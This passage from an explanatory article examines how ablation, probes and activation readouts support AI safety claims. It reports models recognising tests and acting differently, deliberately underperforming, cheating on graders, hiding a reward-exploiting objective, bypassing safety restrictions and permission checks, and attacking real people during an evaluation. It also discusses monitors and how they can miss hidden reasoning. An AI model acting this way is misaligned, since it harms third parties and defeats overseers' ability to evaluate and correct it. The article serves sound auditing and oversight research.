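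The heads with the highest patching scores were also important when ablated. Zeroing the top 125, about 2.4 percent of all heads, reduced accuracy from 71.5 percent to below the 25 percent expected from guessing. This doesn't contradict Khemais, whose example involves ablating one component at a time, because ablating a large group leaves fewer components to compensate for the loss.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can also make little difference when a group of components is ablated. Li and Subramani repeated their main tests with mean ablation, and the drops in accuracy correlated at 0.97 with those from zero ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of maths word problems. Performance on those problems fell by 41 percent with zero ablation and 36 percent with mean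 ablation.

*Thinking Sparks!* is an exception. In its preliminary tests, mean-ablating either of two quite different groups of heads lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the method could hardly distinguish them. The agreement for groups also doesn't extend to rankings of single components, where zero ablation had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with Li and Janson's yardstick.

Some disagreements result from mistakes. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found one in existing code for zeroing an attention head in GPT-2 small. The heads in a layer produce separate outputs, which the layer then mixes together. The code zeroed a slice of the mixed result, so it removed part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. On a word-copying task, the faulty importance scores correlated at 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two top-five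 lists shared no heads.

With the error fixed, the scores were very stable, with a correlation of 0.97 between the rankings of all 144 heads on two halves of the data. Huang scored heads by the probability the model gave to the right word, because accuracy was already 99.5 percent and could stay the same while the model became much less confident. Ablating the top five heads had a far larger effect on new examples than ablating random heads, but there was no reliable evidence that the top heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. Stable scores didn't show that the heads were specific to the task, and couldn't have revealed the coding error, since faulty code can give equally stable results. Huang's code includes a short test that catches the error by checking that the ablated head's own output is zero before the mixing.

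## Safety claims that rest on model internals

AI developers now use evidence from inside their newest models to help argue that those models are safe, so an error in this evidence could do more harm than an error in a study of GPT-2 small. The evidence appears in system cards, which describe the tests a company ran before releasing a model, and in risk reports, which argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

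Developers examine a model's internals because a model that recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios designed to elicit blackmail and other crimes from its model Claude Haiku 4.5. It explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that the model had often written that it was in a test and had probably recognised the tests at other times without mentioning it. Asking the model is not much help because, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, a question like "Does this look like a test?" suggests its own answer. That study instead trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations (the numbers its components produce).

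### Four claims about one internal pattern

Suppose a probe finds a pattern of activity, R, that is strong during tests and weak in real use. An auditor could make four claims about R and the model's good behaviour:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| R carries information | R distinguishes tests from real use | A probe that works on new inputs, including tests and real conversations that look alike |
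| R contributes | Changing R changes the behaviour | A larger effect from suppressing R than from suppressing random patterns equally strongly |
| R is necessary | Without R, the good behaviour stops | Removing R ends the behaviour across a stated range of inputs, without damaging the model generally |
| Nothing else produces the behaviour | R is the only route | A search for other routes, on many kinds of input |

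Evidence for one claim about a component doesn't automatically support another. Component D in the earlier example always wrote 3, so it carried no information about the input, but the network's output still depended on it.

The last claim matters most when the behaviour is harmful, because an auditor would like to say that removing one mechanism makes the model safe. Suppose a coding model cheats whenever component A or component B is active. The table shows how often it cheats on two sets of 100 tasks.

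| Ablated | A and B both active | Only A active |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 100 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A alone changes nothing on the tasks in the middle column because B can replace it, so this result doesn't show that A is uninvolved in cheating. An auditor who had only the tasks in the right-hand column would correctly find that A is necessary for cheating on those tasks, but might wrongly expect that removing it would stop the model from cheating everywhere. Ablating both components stops the cheating on all 200 tasks, though a third component could still cause it on other tasks.

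An ablation can also have no visible effect because the behaviour is rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs during internal use, the model worked around safety restrictions or started other agents with permission checks turned off. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a test with 300 outputs would contain no examples 97 percent of the time, with or without the ablation. Researchers would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example.

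### What developers have reported

For the same model, Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into English. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

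Anthropic had an investigator, itself a Claude model, use the NLA to look for differences between the model's internal state and its words. The investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning, with activations from an early snapshot of the model. People then reviewed the findings, which fell into ten patterns. In one, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had settled on a harmful action before it began writing out reasons for and against. In another, the model had made something up and the descriptions labelled it as made up. During a simulated emotional support conversation, the descriptions referred to a graded evaluation, although neither the prompts nor the replies mentioned graders. Anthropic had seen similar issues in earlier models and did not consider any of them a sign of "significant misalignment concerns".

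These descriptions are evidence that the activations carry information, but an NLA only reads activations, so it can't show that the information affected the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. Finding an applicant's gender in the activations of a lender's model would not by itself show that gender influenced the decision, just as the conditional Shapley value of X2 did not show that the lender's model used income.

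Training also doesn't directly reward an NLA for faithful descriptions. In principle, the two language models could learn to use certain words as a private code that helps with rebuilding but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

The sample limits Anthropic's conclusion too. Monitoring had already flagged these transcripts, so they can't be used to estimate how common each pattern is and are poorly suited to finding harmful reasoning behind outputs that seemed fine. The released model may also differ from the early snapshot.

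Anthropic changed Claude Opus 4.7's internals as well as reading them. According to the technology site All Things How, suppressing the model's representations of being in an evaluation increased deceptive behaviour by more than it had in earlier models. Fewer than 1 percent of transcripts in the main behavioural audit mentioned evaluation, so someone reading them would have had little warning of this effect. Anthropic said the finding needed more work and had not fully resolved it by release.

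This is evidence that the representations contribute to honest behaviour in tests. The comparison with earlier models is a partial control, because any general damage from suppression would probably have affected them as well. But the increase doesn't measure how often the model deceives people in real use, because suppression can push a signal below its normal level in real conversations, much as setting a neuron to zero pushed a model past neutral in the example from Ahmad and colleagues.

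A representation can also carry information but have little effect on behaviour. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, but that evaluation awareness had shown "only modest behavioral effects". Digital Applied (2026) summarises more detailed results for Claude Fable 5. In coding environments where the model had a strong opportunity to exploit the grader, about 24 percent of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example through more hedging, but not the code.

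Claims that a harmful mechanism is absent are much harder to support. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) says that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely" in its models. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, on each model's training, and on the results of the alignment assessment. An earlier Anthropic risk report listed exploratory interpretability work among several reasons to believe that a model could not undermine that assessment, along with others such as the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and tests of its ability to commit sabotage. Anthropic therefore does not rely on internal evidence alone, and the August report accepts that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

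OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra puts more emphasis on text. It lists monitoring of everything the model does, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This can miss reasoning that the model never writes down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The same is true when a search through activations finds no failures.

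### Controls for internal evidence

Almost any interference with a network can change its behaviour, so an auditor has to check how much of an effect is specific to the chosen pattern. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* concerns models that deliberately underperform. On 1,000 questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, a model scored 58.6 percent when prompted to show its true ability and 15.6 percent when prompted to hide it. Earlier work had shown that adding random noise to such a model could restore the hidden ability, so the researchers asked whether patterns related to deception or evaluation awareness worked better than random ones.

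Suppose that suppressing a "deception" pattern raised the score from 15.6 to 40 percent, while suppressing a random pattern raised it to 35 percent. Only 5 of the 24.4 points would then be specific to deception. For a fair comparison, the auditor should choose random patterns from the same layer and suppress them equally strongly.

Comparing the chosen pattern with one random pattern is not enough. A pattern with no real effect has a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random ones. But if the auditor tries ten such patterns, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass this test. The auditor can avoid this by choosing a pattern on one set of inputs and testing it on another.

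It also helps to measure an unrelated ability before and after altering a model's activations, since the model might deceive less only because it has become worse at everything. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes a concern from earlier research that such changes can make a model perform worse.

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many patterns with only a few active at a time, need further checks. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* objects that researchers usually judge these patterns by the examples that activate them most. A pattern labeled "deception" should also stay inactive for sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases. Researchers should state in advance what would refute the label, which most papers do not do. For example, strengthening the pattern might fail to make outputs more deceptive, or no similar pattern might appear in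 an autoencoder trained with another seed.

Repeating the test with zero, mean and resample ablation shows whether the result depends on the replacement value. It doesn't reveal backup components, since B would compensate for the loss of A under all three methods. To detect backups, the auditor has to ablate components together and compare the damage with that from ablating random groups of the same size.

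### Testing the same claim through behaviour

Many claims about a model's internals imply something about its behaviour that an auditor can test without seeing any activations. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge score the internal readouts of each audit transcript for evaluation awareness on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected the awareness to a particular choice by the model. The evidence for this is still a reading of activations, although it sounds like a claim that the awareness contributed to the choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour.

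*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured such an effect directly. Fable is the version of the model for general use, with stronger safeguards than Mythos. In an environment that tempts models to cheat, peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 |
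|---|---|---|
| Mythos transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness | 35% | 43% |
| Fable's cheating rate without the line | 57% | 34% |
| Fable's cheating rate with the line | 53% | 7% |

The internal scores of the two versions are fairly close, but the line reduced cheating by 27 percentage points in one and 4 in the other. The measures are not directly comparable, because the experiment used an explicit hint in a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Still, the result gives the direction that cheema found missing. If Fable 5.2 cheats less when it recognises a test, those tests will underestimate how much it cheats elsewhere.

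Behavioural tests can also check claims about what a model "knows". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that analyses of its internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a related failure at the UK's AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software or services that the victims depend on) against real people uninvolved in the task. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

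This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the relevant information was present inside the model. It also shows that the information may do little to restrain the model. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

### Looking for a planted flaw

Researchers can test the reliability of an auditing method on a model with a known flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes an exercise of this kind by Marks and colleagues. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the flaw, investigated the model using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and training data.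 Several found the hidden objective and the specific biases, but the team without access to the training data failed. Since success depended heavily on the data, the exercise doesn't show how much access to internals helped.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide better evidence on that question by having AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents equipped with an NLA did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Goyal and colleagues that internal access was crucial for detecting lies. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to a benchmark for comparing auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

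Auditors need success rates from exercises like these to know how much a clean result lowers the chance that a model has a serious flaw. Suppose that chance starts at 10 percent, and that auditors wrongly report a flaw in 10 percent of sound models. If they find 75 percent of real flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to about 3 percent. If they find only 25 percent, it lowers the chance to about 8.5 percent. Both figures assume that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody can be sure of because no one has thought to plant the kinds of flaws that matter most.

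### How much weight internal evidence can bear

The case for using internal evidence is that it has already revealed things that outputs did not, such as the effect of suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.7. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in how a task is scored and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but other researchers can test the probes on new cases.

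Critics can reply that internal evidence depends too much on the method. The two techniques that Li and Subramani compared gave largely different results for which components form a circuit, and a developer that audits itself can choose which technique's results to report.

That objection weakens a clean result much more than it weakens a warning. If a readout suggests that a model recognised a test, investigators can check it with an ablation or a behavioural experiment, so even a fairly unreliable method can be useful. A clean readout gives them nothing to check, and another method might have found something. Anthropic used internals to produce such warnings when it monitored Claude Mythos Preview during training. According to *Section 4b*, part of a third-party summary of the system card, an automated pipeline sampled transcripts and flagged them using patterns for deception, reward hacking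 and evaluation awareness. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, adds that Anthropic used gradients to identify which patterns were causally important. Like attribution patching, gradient-based estimates can miss nonlinear effects.

The Google DeepMind paper defines a safety case as an argument, which others can assess, showing how a developer has reduced risks to an appropriate level. The paper discusses two kinds for misaligned models. In one, the developer argues that the model is unable to cause the harm, and in the other, that safeguards would control it even if it tried. Neither requires proof that the network contains no harmful mechanism, the claim that internal evidence supports least well.

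Banks are also considering monitoring of this kind. In the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts compute its output. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), on language models in finance, comparing a model's answers to slightly different inputs can reveal bias but provides little insight into the model's internal structure, whereas sparse autoencoders could help a bank find and correct a biased representation.

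Suppose a probe shows that a bank's loan model represents the applicant's sex. The model could have inferred this from a first name and not used it in its decision. To show that the representation contributes to refusals, the bank would have to suppress it and compare the effect with that of suppressing random patterns. It should also change the recorded sex and the name on real applications and see whether the decisions change. If the probe found nothing, the bank would still need to run this second test, because the model might represent sex in a way the probe can't detect.
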